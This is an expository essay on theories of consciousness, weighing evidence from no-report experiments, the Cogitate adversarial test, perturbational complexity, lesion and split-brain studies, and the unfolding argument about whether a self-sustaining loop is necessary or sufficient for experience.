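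### Seeing and reporting

Reporting is the most obvious of these results. Someone who sees a digit in an experiment usually has to remember it, judge it and report it, and any of these could cause a late response.

Because of this, the workspace theory has already lost one of its proposed markers of consciousness, the P3b, a broad wave over the back of the head that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (Dehaene, 2026) describes a series of experiments that the psychologist Michael Pitts began. Shapes appeared in the background while people did a distracting task, and many people failed to notice them. After the experimenters asked about the shapes, people tended to notice them, although they were still irrelevant to the task. The P3b appeared only in the last stage, when the task was about the shapes themselves.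 Dehaene now accepts that a person can become aware of something without a P3b.

Cohen et al. (2024) compared masked faces that people had to report with masked faces shown while they looked out for a rare green circle. A signal at about 250 to 300 milliseconds followed awareness with or without a report. The P3b and a longer-lasting pattern of activity appeared only with a report. The missing long-lasting pattern is a more serious problem for the workspace theory than the missing P3b, because its theorists predict sustained activity, whichever wave accompanies it. Dehaene cites a submitted manuscript in which he and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments and found a lasting pattern after 200 milliseconds whenever people were aware of the pictures, even without a P3b. The two analyses disagree about whether awareness always comes with lasting activity, which is the main question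 for a theory of self-sustaining activity.

Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026), in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, tried to separate seeing from reporting more cleanly. Participants played an absorbing video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and a prompt asked whether they had seen anything. On these trials, a first wave distinguished seen from unseen pictures at about 220 to 270 milliseconds and a second at about 320 to 550. The P3b came only at about 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, after the prompt. The researchers then trained a program on these trials and used it to sort the other two thirds, which had no reports, into seen and unseen. The trials without reports showed the two earlier waves but no P3b.

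The second wave is a reasonable candidate for the sustained stage the theory needs. But the program learned from reports what "seen" looks like, so its labels are only as accurate as those reports. Nartker et al. (2024) found that people in experiments like this are biased towards saying they noticed nothing, so participants may have been slightly aware in some "unseen" trials. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, describe the opposite problem, that without any report the experimenter doesn't know what the participant experienced. Researchers can reduce the effects of reporting, but they can't do without reports entirely.

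Animal experiments have similar limits. If each eye sees a different moving pattern, perception alternates between the two, and small eye movements reveal which one is dominant. Dehaene describes recordings from monkeys in which prefrontal neurons that respond to upward or downward motion switched on and off with the dominant pattern, even though the monkeys gave no report. So prefrontal activity can track perception without a report, although earlier human brain scans had suggested that frontal activity when perception switches is lower if nobody has to report it. But as with the choice signals across the mouse brain, neurons may carry information about a process without taking part in it.

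### A test that both sides agreed on

In the Cogitate Consortium, proponents of the workspace theory and of integrated information theory designed an experiment with neutral researchers and agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, reports the results.

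The researchers tested 256 people. Of these, 120 lay in a brain scanner, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded from outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes already implanted in their brains. Everyone looked for a few rare targets among plainly visible faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers focused on the pictures that didn't matter for the task.

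| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what the person sees? | Prefrontal cortex must carry it | The back of the cortex is enough | Both areas revealed whether it was a face or an object; only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| How does the brain maintain a percept? | A burst in prefrontal cortex at the start and another at the end | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | A burst at the start but not at the end; 25 of 657 electrodes at the back followed the picture's duration |
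| Which areas interact? | A brief exchange between visual and prefrontal areas | A lasting exchange between higher and lower visual areas | Neither on the agreed measure; a further measure found brief exchanges |

The workspace theory's clearest failure was the missing burst of activity when the picture disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The method could detect this pattern, since 10 electrodes in visual areas showed it, and many prefrontal electrodes had responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. According to the theory, a change in what a person is aware of updates the workspace, and going from a face to a blank screen looks like an obvious change. Prefrontal activity also did not indicate which particular face or object people were looking at.

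Integrated information theory did better on duration, passing the test that both sides had agreed on. But it failed on the prediction closest to a self-sustaining loop, that higher and lower visual areas would stay synchronised for as long as the experience lasted. The synchrony the researchers found ended within 0.75 seconds, occurred at lower frequencies than predicted, and resulted mostly from both areas responding to the same picture.

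Dehaene replies that a burst at the end was never a core prediction. The protocol predicted one only if people consciously noticed the picture disappear, and he thinks their thoughts had probably moved on by then. He also says that visual neurons respond for as long as a picture is present even under general anaesthesia, so their lasting activity doesn't particularly support integrated information theory. Nobody tested Φ, the theory's central quantity. Because all the pictures were visible, the experiment couldn't separate conscious from unconscious processing.

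The first point is testable. People respond late to a sound while a picture occupies their minds, so the delay shows when the picture occupies them. In *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, the appearance of a picture delayed responses to a sound even if the picture was irrelevant, whereas its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect. This fits Dehaene's reply well. But the delay measures how long the picture takes up a limited central stage of processing, which is the workspace theory's own test of consciousness. Lamme, for example, could say that people still saw the picture after it stopped occupying them.

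Defenders of integrated information theory answer that poor sampling may explain why the experiment did not find the predicted synchrony. The epilepsy patients had only 12 electrodes in the two lowest visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They add that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies than they predicted. The point about sampling is fair, but the point about frequency revises the prediction after the result. The consortium had foreseen that either side could revise its claims about brain areas and keep the central idea of its theory.

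Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that theories often share the predictions that experiments test. Some higher-order theories also expect prefrontal cortex to supply the content of experience, and recurrent processing theory also expects to find that content at the back of the brain. One result may therefore support or damage several theories.

Other collaborations have not yet changed this picture. The video game experiment by Pitts and colleagues comes from the second half of the Cogitate project. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. A separate consortium, INTREPID, is testing integrated information theory against active inference and a third theory, neurorepresentationalism. *Integrated information and predictive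 processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares these theories' claims as groundwork for the experiments.

### The echo of a magnetic pulse

Studies of content need a conscious participant, so they reveal little about what a brain loses when consciousness disappears altogether. The neurologist Marcello Massimini and his colleagues studied this with a method that doesn't require anyone to respond. They held a magnetic coil against the scalp to make the neurons underneath fire, and recorded the electrical response across the head. In a 2005 study of six people, the response during waking spread to areas several centimetres away. In deep sleep it was stronger at first, but it soon died out near the coil.

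In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Massimini and others turned this into a number, the perturbational complexity index. They calculate it as follows:

1. Deliver many pulses and average the responses.
2. Estimate the activity at each place in the cortex at each moment, and write 1 if it is clearly above its level before the pulse and 0 if not.
3. Measure how far a computer can compress the resulting table of 0s and 1s.
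4. Adjust for the share of 1s in the table, so that a large response doesn't score highly just for being large.

The string 0101010101010101 compresses well, because "01 eight times" describes it completely. An irregular string of the same length has no such short description. A response that stays in one spot gives a table of mostly 0s, and one that is the same everywhere repeats the same row, so both compress well. The index is high only if the response is both widespread and varied, which is roughly what Tononi and Edelman required of the dynamic core.

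The index was between 0.44 and 0.67 in healthy people who were awake, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics midazolam, propofol and xenon. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, scored in the waking range. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error in 150 people who could say, then or later, whether they had experienced anything. They then tested patients with severe brain injuries and found that 36 of 38 with minimal signs of consciousness scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of 43 whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative.

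Those nine may be conscious but unable to show it, or the index may be wrong about them, and nobody has an independent way to check. The cut-off depends on what people said about their experience, so the index applies evidence from those reports to people who can't report anything.

In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues used anaesthesia to distinguish unconsciousness from unresponsiveness. They gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine, six people each, until they stopped responding, and measured how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse was. Under propofol the response stayed local. Under xenon it was large and spread widely but was the same everywhere. Both groups had a low complexity index and recalled no experience on waking. Under ketamine the response was as complex as in waking, and the volunteers described long, vivid dreams. In this study, the index therefore tracked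 reported experience better than behaviour.

The response under xenon is a problem for the view that strong, widespread activity is enough for consciousness. The experiments support theories that require activity to be both shared and varied, but they don't favour integrated information theory over the workspace theory, since on either theory a conscious brain should respond like this. They also don't show that loops are responsible. Recordings from inside the skulls of epilepsy patients suggest why the response breaks off in deep sleep. After the pulse, the neurons fall silent together for a fraction of a second, and when they start firing again they no longer follow the original signal. This would interrupt a one-way chain as well as a loop.

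### Does anaesthesia make the brain more stable?

Two studies of anaesthetised monkeys seem to contradict each other. Guillermo Solovey and colleagues concluded in 2015 that losing consciousness makes cortical activity more stable, while Adam Eisen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the anaesthetic propofol makes it less stable.

Both groups asked how quickly a small disturbance dies away. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the disturbance by a fixed number. If the number is 0.9, the disturbance halves in about 7 steps, and if it is 0.99, in about 69. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows. Cortical activity combines many patterns, each with its own multiplier, which researchers estimate by fitting equations to the recordings.

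Solovey and colleagues used a sheet of electrodes over one whole hemisphere to record monkeys' brain activity while several anaesthetics took effect and wore off. They counted the patterns with a multiplier close to 1, which are at the edge of instability. The number fell as the monkeys lost consciousness, whichever drug they had received, and rose again as they recovered. Eisen and colleagues gave only propofol and recorded from inside four areas of cortex. They used a new method that takes account of recent activity as well as current activity. Under the drug, disturbances died away more slowly, and activity took longer to return to its previous level after the monkeys heard a tone. Strengthening inhibition in simulated networks had the same effect.

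Differences in method may explain part of the clash. Suppose a disturbance makes activity swing up and down once every six steps while shrinking by 5 per cent a step, so the true multiplier is 0.95. If a researcher records from a single electrode and predicts each value only from the one before, the best-fitting multiplier is about 0.5, because the swing back is treated as rapid decline. Predicting from the last two values gives the correct answer. Recording from a large sheet of electrodes reduces this problem but may not remove it, which could matter for propofol because the drug produces strong slow rhythms. The studies also differed in where they recorded and in whether they counted the patterns near the edge or estimated how slowly disturbances died away, so both descriptions might be true of the same brain.

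If Eisen and colleagues are right, activity in an unconscious brain can continue for longer after its cause ends than activity in a waking one. Lasting activity by itself would then be a poor sign of consciousness, as seizures already suggest. Cariani and Baker could still say that the signals lasted in a scrambled form.

### Near a critical point

Both groups also thought that a waking brain must respond readily without its activity running out of control. Many neuroscientists describe a brain balanced this way as close to a critical point, the boundary between two types of behaviour.

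Suppose each active neuron sets off *m* others on average. If *m* is below 1, a cascade averages 1/(1 − *m*) neurons in total, which is 10 for *m* = 0.9 and 100 for *m* = 0.99. If *m* is above 1, a cascade can grow until something stops it. At exactly 1, the critical point, cascades come in all sizes. A brain with *m* far below 1 would barely pass signals on, and one with *m* far above 1 would turn them into seizures.

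Tucker, Luu and Friston (2025), in *The Criticality of Consciousness*, propose that waking consciousness depends on this balance. In their account, one memory system mainly excites the cortex and makes predictions, and another mainly inhibits it and corrects errors. The two take turns in the stages of sleep and work together in waking, when they have to stay balanced. This is a hypothesis, but others have tested the general idea. In 2022 Daniel Toker and colleagues found that slow cortical rhythms in humans and macaques moved away from a critical point in anaesthesia and generalised seizures, and closer to it under psychedelic drugs. In 2024 Charlotte Maschke and colleagues analysed recordings of resting brain activity from volunteers under propofol, xenon and ketamine. Activity moved away from criticality under propofol and xenon, when people were unconscious. Its closeness to criticality,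 measured without a pulse, also predicted each person's perturbational complexity index.

This is some evidence that the two measures reflect the same property of a conscious brain. But critical points also occur in things that nobody thinks are conscious, such as an iron magnet, which reaches one at about 770°C, the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. Researchers also define criticality in several ways, and a recording can look close to the critical point by one definition but not by another. The experiments show that consciousness and near-critical activity come and go together under certain drugs, but not that consciousness depends on near-critical activity, because the drugs change much else in the brain.

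### What survives damage?

Brain damage gives better evidence of what consciousness requires, since a person who remains conscious after losing an area doesn't need that area to be conscious. Most of this research has focused on the prefrontal cortex, because the workspace theory gives it a leading role and many people would look there for a central controller.

Dehaene describes a study that showed masked digits to 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. They needed a longer delay before the mask than healthy people did to see the digits, especially if the damage was near the front. Even when they named the digits as accurately as healthy people, they reported seeing them less often. Dehaene concludes that the area plays a causal role in conscious access. However, the patients could still see the digits if the delay was long enough. They may also have become more cautious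 about saying "seen". Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige cite other evidence that the anterior prefrontal cortex matters more for how accurately people judge their own perceptions than for the perceptions themselves.

Damage to both hemispheres is more informative, because one can't make up for the other. In the 1930s the neurologist Richard Brickner described a patient who had lost large parts of both frontal lobes to tumour surgery. His judgment and self-control suffered badly, but he could hold a conversation and was plainly conscious. Opponents of the workspace theory often cite such cases. In 2017 Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied that these operations usually spared some prefrontal tissue, and that a bedside conversation can miss deficits in perception. Still, the cases are hard to reconcile with a controller that occupies the whole frontal lobe and has to receive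 everything a person experiences. They are compatible with a network that includes prefrontal areas and can work with some of them missing.

Small injuries deep in the brain do more harm, and damage to parts of the upper brainstem can cause a coma. The neuroscientist Björn Merker has proposed that this region is the core of the conscious state and that the cortex supplies much of the content. Tucker and colleagues mention children born without most of their cortex who still respond socially in ways that seem to require consciousness. This is the best evidence for a single centre, but we would also expect it if the brainstem keeps the rest of the brain awake, as a power supply keeps a computer on without doing its calculations. In either case, the centre would not have to be a homunculus.

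Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found in the 1960s that if they flashed the name of an object on the left, a patient might say she had seen nothing while her left hand picked out the correct object. A central controller would not have denied seeing a word while acting on it, and on the usual interpretation the operation leaves two systems that can each perceive and act.

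In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account with extensive tests of two split-brain patients. Neither could compare a shape on the left with one on the right, so visual processing was still divided. But both could say whether something was present anywhere in view, and roughly where, by speaking or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues inferred that the operation divides perception without producing two conscious perceivers. This would be a problem for theories that explain the unity of experience by a constant exchange of signals across the cortex, because the operation removes most of the exchange between the hemispheres. Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that one hemisphere can cue the other, for example by a small movement that the other notices, and that some pathways below the cortex remain intact. If so, the patients' unified answers don't prove that they have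 a single awareness. Two patients are also a very small sample.

The dispute is hard to settle because every test relies on a spoken answer or a hand response. If the right hemisphere has an experience that it can't put into words, the experimenter learns about it only from what the left hand does, and an action can be appropriate even when no experience accompanies it.

A clear result from studies of brain damage would also apply only to human brains. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, recommend testing theories of consciousness on humans first, because researchers can combine behaviour and brain recordings with people's first-person knowledge of their own experience. This order is sensible, but a loop could be necessary for consciousness in humans and unnecessary in other creatures. An octopus has no cerebral cortex, so even if everyone who lost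 a certain cortical loop lost consciousness, that alone wouldn't tell us whether an octopus can feel pain.

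## Is a self-sustaining loop enough for consciousness?

Even if every conscious person needs a certain type of loop in the brain, that loop may not be enough to make anything conscious. Many loops seem to involve no experience. A candle flame melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour gives off the heat that melts more wax. In some heart disorders, an electrical impulse travels round a ring of muscle and keeps exciting tissue it has already crossed. This is close to what Cariani and Baker mean by a signal that regenerates itself, but nobody thinks the muscle becomes aware. A thermostat also forms a loop with the room, because it switches on the heating and then responds to the warmth.

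A theorist can exclude these cases by adding conditions, such as requiring the loop to carry a signal, which the flame doesn't, or to stand for something, which the impulse in the heart doesn't. But each added condition then accounts for part of the explanation, so it becomes less clear how much the loop contributes.

### A handful of neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, find the same problem in theories that are only about neurons. For each of the main proposals, they describe a network that meets its criterion but is so small that hardly anyone would call it conscious. Two neurons that excite each other are a recurrent system. Three connected neurons can fire in synchrony. Seven are enough for a "resonant" state, in which competing neurons and the neurons that feed them keep each other active. Three of the seven compete, three supply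 the input and one regulates the rest. This seven-neuron network can learn and hold an item in working memory.

Nine neurons are enough to meet the criteria for Edelman and Tononi's dynamic core, which has to be both unified and varied. Herzog and his co-authors arrange them in three groups of three, with very weak connections between the groups. Suppose each neuron can be in any of 1,024 states, written as ten binary digits. The neurons in a group settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds and each later digit in half the time of the one before, so they agree on all ten in just under 200 milliseconds. Each group is then tightly unified, nearly separate from the others and capable of 1,024 different states. A defender of the theory could object that the variety lies inside single neurons and not in the pattern they form, but that would be a new criterion.

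The most obvious reply is that the number of neurons matters. Herzog and his co-authors imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours. If a line of three isn't conscious, it is hard to see why this one would be. So the way neurons are connected must matter too, but nobody knows how complex the connections have to be. *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026), a review of current theories, reports that the evidence doesn't establish a threshold for the number of neurons, the size of the brain or its complexity. Requiring intelligence as well doesn't help much, since a pocket calculator works out the square root of 2 better than most people.

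Other theorists would require a self-model. But a second neuron that fires whenever the first is active registers the first one's state, as a fuel gauge registers the level in a tank. Rosenthal could say that this isn't a thought. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, argue that theories of this kind face a dilemma. If representing one's own state is this simple, a tiny network can do it. If it is the sort of thinking human brains do, the theory doesn't tell us which other systems are conscious. Doerig and his colleagues allow that a theory might escape the dilemma by becoming more precise.

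A theory could also require a body. In *Can artificial systems become conscious?*, Schilling and Krauss (2026) propose that consciousness depends on "recursive embodied closure", a continuous loop that runs through a cognitive system, its body and its surroundings. The system predicts what will happen, acts, regulates its internal state and updates its models of itself and the world. Two neurons in a dish don't do this, but a robot vacuum cleaner does something like it when it maps a room, plans a route and returns to its dock because its battery is low. Schilling and Krauss could require a richer self-model, but they don't say how rich it has to be.

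Loops may still be necessary for consciousness, just as a fire needs oxygen even though oxygen alone doesn't start one. Herzog and colleagues accept that recurrence, attention and complexity may each be part of what consciousness requires. They argue only against the claim that any one of them is enough.

A theorist can also accept that the small networks are conscious. According to *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, integrated information theory allows consciousness in a single photodiode, a thermostat and even an isolated proton, whose three quarks interact. Tononi has defended such results by saying that common sense is often wrong. This is fair, since nobody has observed that two neurons are unconscious. But if small networks have experiences, we need to know what happens when they join. Two networks of three neurons might merge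 into one subject, remain two, or form further subjects out of new combinations, and a human brain contains an enormous number of such networks. The theory's rule is to count only the system whose integration is at a maximum. However, nobody can test this rule on a few neurons, because they can't report whether they are conscious.

Albantakis (2025), who defends integrated information theory, says in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that we can validate a theory only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. On this view, we should first find the theory that best explains human consciousness and then accept what it implies about small networks. Scientists often extend theories beyond the cases they can test. But experiments on people can't show whether a loop would be enough without the rest of a working brain, because in a person the two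 always come together.

### Unfolding a loop

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) raises a different problem for the claim that consciousness needs a loop at all. It relies on the mathematical result that a one-way network can match the inputs and outputs of any recurrent network as closely as we like.

For example, the self-exciting unit described earlier, with a connection of strength 2.5, goes from 0.30 to 0.36, 0.45 and 0.56 in three steps. Three units in a row can produce the same values. Each receives the activity of the one before through a connection of strength 2.5 and applies the same formula once. If we feed 0.30 into the row, the three units' activities are 0.36, 0.45 and 0.56, in that order. If we feed in 0.10, the loop and the row both give 0.06, 0.02 and 0.00. The loop and the row give the same result after three steps for any starting value, but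 no unit in the row affects itself or an earlier unit.

Unfolding a thousand steps of a loop in this way would take a thousand units. The row matches the loop only for a fixed number of steps, while the loop can keep going. Doerig and his co-authors accept that an unfolded brain would be impractical. They suggest that our brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull, and that this could explain why measures of integration are high in waking people even if integration isn't what makes them conscious.

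Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that depend on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it examines their internal workings.
4. We can't assume in advance that particular internal workings indicate consciousness, because we are trying to find out which ones do.

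They conclude that a theory on which only the recurrent system is conscious is false if its supporters admit that the feedforward system may be conscious too. If its supporters deny this, no experiment could show that they are right.

Suppose surgeons replaced the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sent exactly the same signals to the rest of her brain. She would still say that she enjoys the sound of rain. But if conscious hearing requires recurrent processing in those areas, she no longer consciously hears anything and hasn't noticed.

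The problem also arises in the other direction. Doerig and colleagues take a feedforward network that reports seeing a cat and insert a device with very high Φ, followed by a network that exactly undoes the device's effect on the signal, so the report stays the same. But according to integrated information theory, the system is now highly conscious and, depending on the device's structure, might be experiencing the smell of ham.

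They think theories about functions escape the argument. For example, a global workspace could consist of a row of layers, each copying its contents to the next, while systems for memory and speech take input from whichever layer they need. The contents would be available throughout the network without a loop. The workspace theory therefore escapes the argument only if its supporters don't insist on recurrence. Cariani and Baker are more vulnerable to it because they require signals to travel round a circuit and return to their starting point.

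Usher and colleagues object that this reasoning would rule out far too much. The same behaviour can result from different algorithms as well as from different wiring. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot, Blockhead, that finds each of its replies in an enormous table of sensible things to say. It would behave just like a person with a global workspace, so by the same reasoning no experiment could support the workspace theory either. Usher and colleagues quote a reply from *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) that if we define a workspace by its function, the table has one too. But looking up a sentence is a different process from making information available to memory, planning and speech. If that difference doesn't matter, only outward behaviour does, and the workspace theory was supposed to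 be about more than behaviour.

Usher and his co-authors also argue that we have evidence of consciousness besides behaviour. Each of us knows from our own case what it is like to see. A researcher could disrupt feedback in her own visual cortex with a magnetic pulse and notice whether her experience changed, without assuming any theory is true. We also believe other people's reports partly because their brains resemble ours, and a feedforward robot's doesn't. In addition, the cerebellum, which processes signals largely in one direction, seems to contribute little to human consciousness although it has more neurons than the cortex.

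Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answer that integrated information theory separates experience from everything we can measure. If experience makes no difference to what people say, we can't trust their reports of it. But the theory starts from claims about what experience is like, so its supporters would have undermined their own starting point.

The effect of the magnetic pulse is good evidence that human brains use loops to see. It can't settle the dispute, because disrupting a loop also changes the signals that the area sends elsewhere. To find out whether the loop itself matters, we would have to remove it and keep its output the same, as the imaginary implant does, and that is hard to do in a real experiment.

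The difference between a loop and a row is still scientific, because we can test for it by intervening. If we silence the self-exciting unit after the second step, its activity ends, but if we silence the first unit of the row after it has passed on its activity, the final result is still 0.56. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) uses a loop of two variables to make a similar point, that unfolding preserves inputs and outputs but not the mechanism. We can discover by intervening which mechanism a brain has, but this doesn't settle whether experience depends on the mechanism.

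*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that Lamme's recurrent processing theory can be read as a claim about either an abstract algorithm or a physical causal structure. The row arguably runs the same algorithm as the loop, since it repeatedly applies one operation to its own results, but its causal structure is different. The theory is therefore much more vulnerable to the unfolding argument if it is about causal structure.

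The choice makes no difference to the homunculus regress. Neither the loop nor the row contains an observer, because each unit only responds to its input. In this example, the simplicity of the units prevents a regress, even in the row, which has no loop.

### Would a machine with the right loop be conscious?

Ravuri thinks a theory of consciousness should tell us how to build a conscious system, and says that a synthetic system with a self-sustaining membrane would appear indistinguishable from a conscious human. Even if that is true, a feedforward copy of it would appear just as human without having a membrane, so appearing human isn't enough to show that a machine has one.

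Schilling and Krauss reject any inner "pilot" and identify the subject with a self-model that the whole system keeps updating. They argue that the brain, body and surroundings could all be simulated. Their main example is a simulation of a fruit fly's neural wiring, which groomed itself and looked for food when researchers connected it to a virtual body in a virtual world. They say that, if their assumptions are right, it might be one of the simplest available candidates for minimal consciousness. They also argue that if we gradually replaced a person's neurons with equivalent artificial parts, it would be implausible for her experience to vanish while her behaviour, memory and self-model stayed the same. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness depends on the brain's material, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on their loop. If preserving what the parts do is enough,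 then unfolding the brain's internal loops into a feedforward network should preserve her experience too. The loop through the body and the world would remain, since a feedforward network that controls a body still gets feedback from its actions, but a thermostat has that sort of loop too. They suggest testing whether such loops give machines more stable self-models, and admit that these tests wouldn't measure experience directly.

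### What remains after the regress has ended

Replacing an inner observer with a loop removes an explanation that could not work, but it doesn't follow that the loop explains experience. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems are to explain functions, such as how we tell things apart, combine information, monitor our own states and report them, and we solve each one by finding out how the brain performs the function. The hard problem is to explain why performing any of these functions comes with experience.

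If neuroscientists discovered exactly how a loop keeps the smell of coffee active, makes it available to memory and speech, and includes it in a self-model, they would have explained how a person recognises, remembers and describes the smell. According to Chalmers, they would still not have explained why it smells like anything to that person, which he calls the hard problem. The same problem arises for a feedforward network and for a homunculus. Adding an inner observer doesn't solve it, because we could still ask why watching the inner screen feels like anything.

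Whether loops produce experience is an open question. There could be a basic law that a certain type of loop always comes with experience, just as physics has basic laws that we don't explain by anything deeper. A loop of that type would then be enough to produce experience, although describing the loop wouldn't tell us why.

Dennett denies that anything is left to explain once we have accounted for what people can do and say, including what they say about their experience. Frankish defends a similar view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). He compares consciousness to apparent cases of moving objects by thought. We could respond to such a case by revising physics, looking for a known force that explains it, or finding out how the trick works. Illusionists take the last approach to consciousness. They hold that introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of complicated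 brain processes, which makes those processes seem to have a simple, private feel that they lack.

Illusionism is compatible with a loop theory of consciousness. According to Frankish, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposes that the brain's evaluative responses to a stimulus interact with incoming signals to create complex feedback. On this view, when the brain monitors the feedback, the feedback seems to have magical properties, and this illusion makes us more interested in our own lives.

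A common objection is that an illusion needs someone to have it. If "someone" means a spectator inside the brain, Frankish can reply that the only audience is the whole organism, the same answer that worked for Graziano's theory and the multiple drafts model.

Searle's version of the retort doesn't involve an inner spectator. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but Searle says that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality", so if a toothache seems to hurt, it hurts. Frankish replies that if "seems" means having an experience with that feel, Searle is right, but trivially so. Illusionists instead mean that the person represents herself as having such an experience, which she could do without having one.

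Searle's defenders can say that the pain is part of the data, not a theory about it. Frankish answers that this requires a form of access to our experience that can't go wrong, and no causal process in the brain is that reliable. Even if we had such access, we would need ordinary, fallible representations to think or talk about what we learned through it. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), a reply to his critics, he says that treating the feel as a datum begs the question. But someone with a toothache may think that he begs the question too, by assuming that a pain can seem to hurt without hurting. She can be sure that it hurts without being infallible about every detail of her pain.

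Illusionists need to explain how the brain could represent a feel that nothing has, which Frankish admits is a major challenge. One of his suggestions is that we combine an ability to recognise our own brain states with a general idea of a simple, private quality. We would then be like a credulous guest at a séance who points at something real and talks about "that kind of ectoplasm". If this is right, a loop matters only if it helps to produce such representations and the reactions to them. A flame and an impulse going round a ring of heart muscle both sustain themselves without doing this, so even an illusionist should deny that a self-sustaining loop is enough for consciousness.
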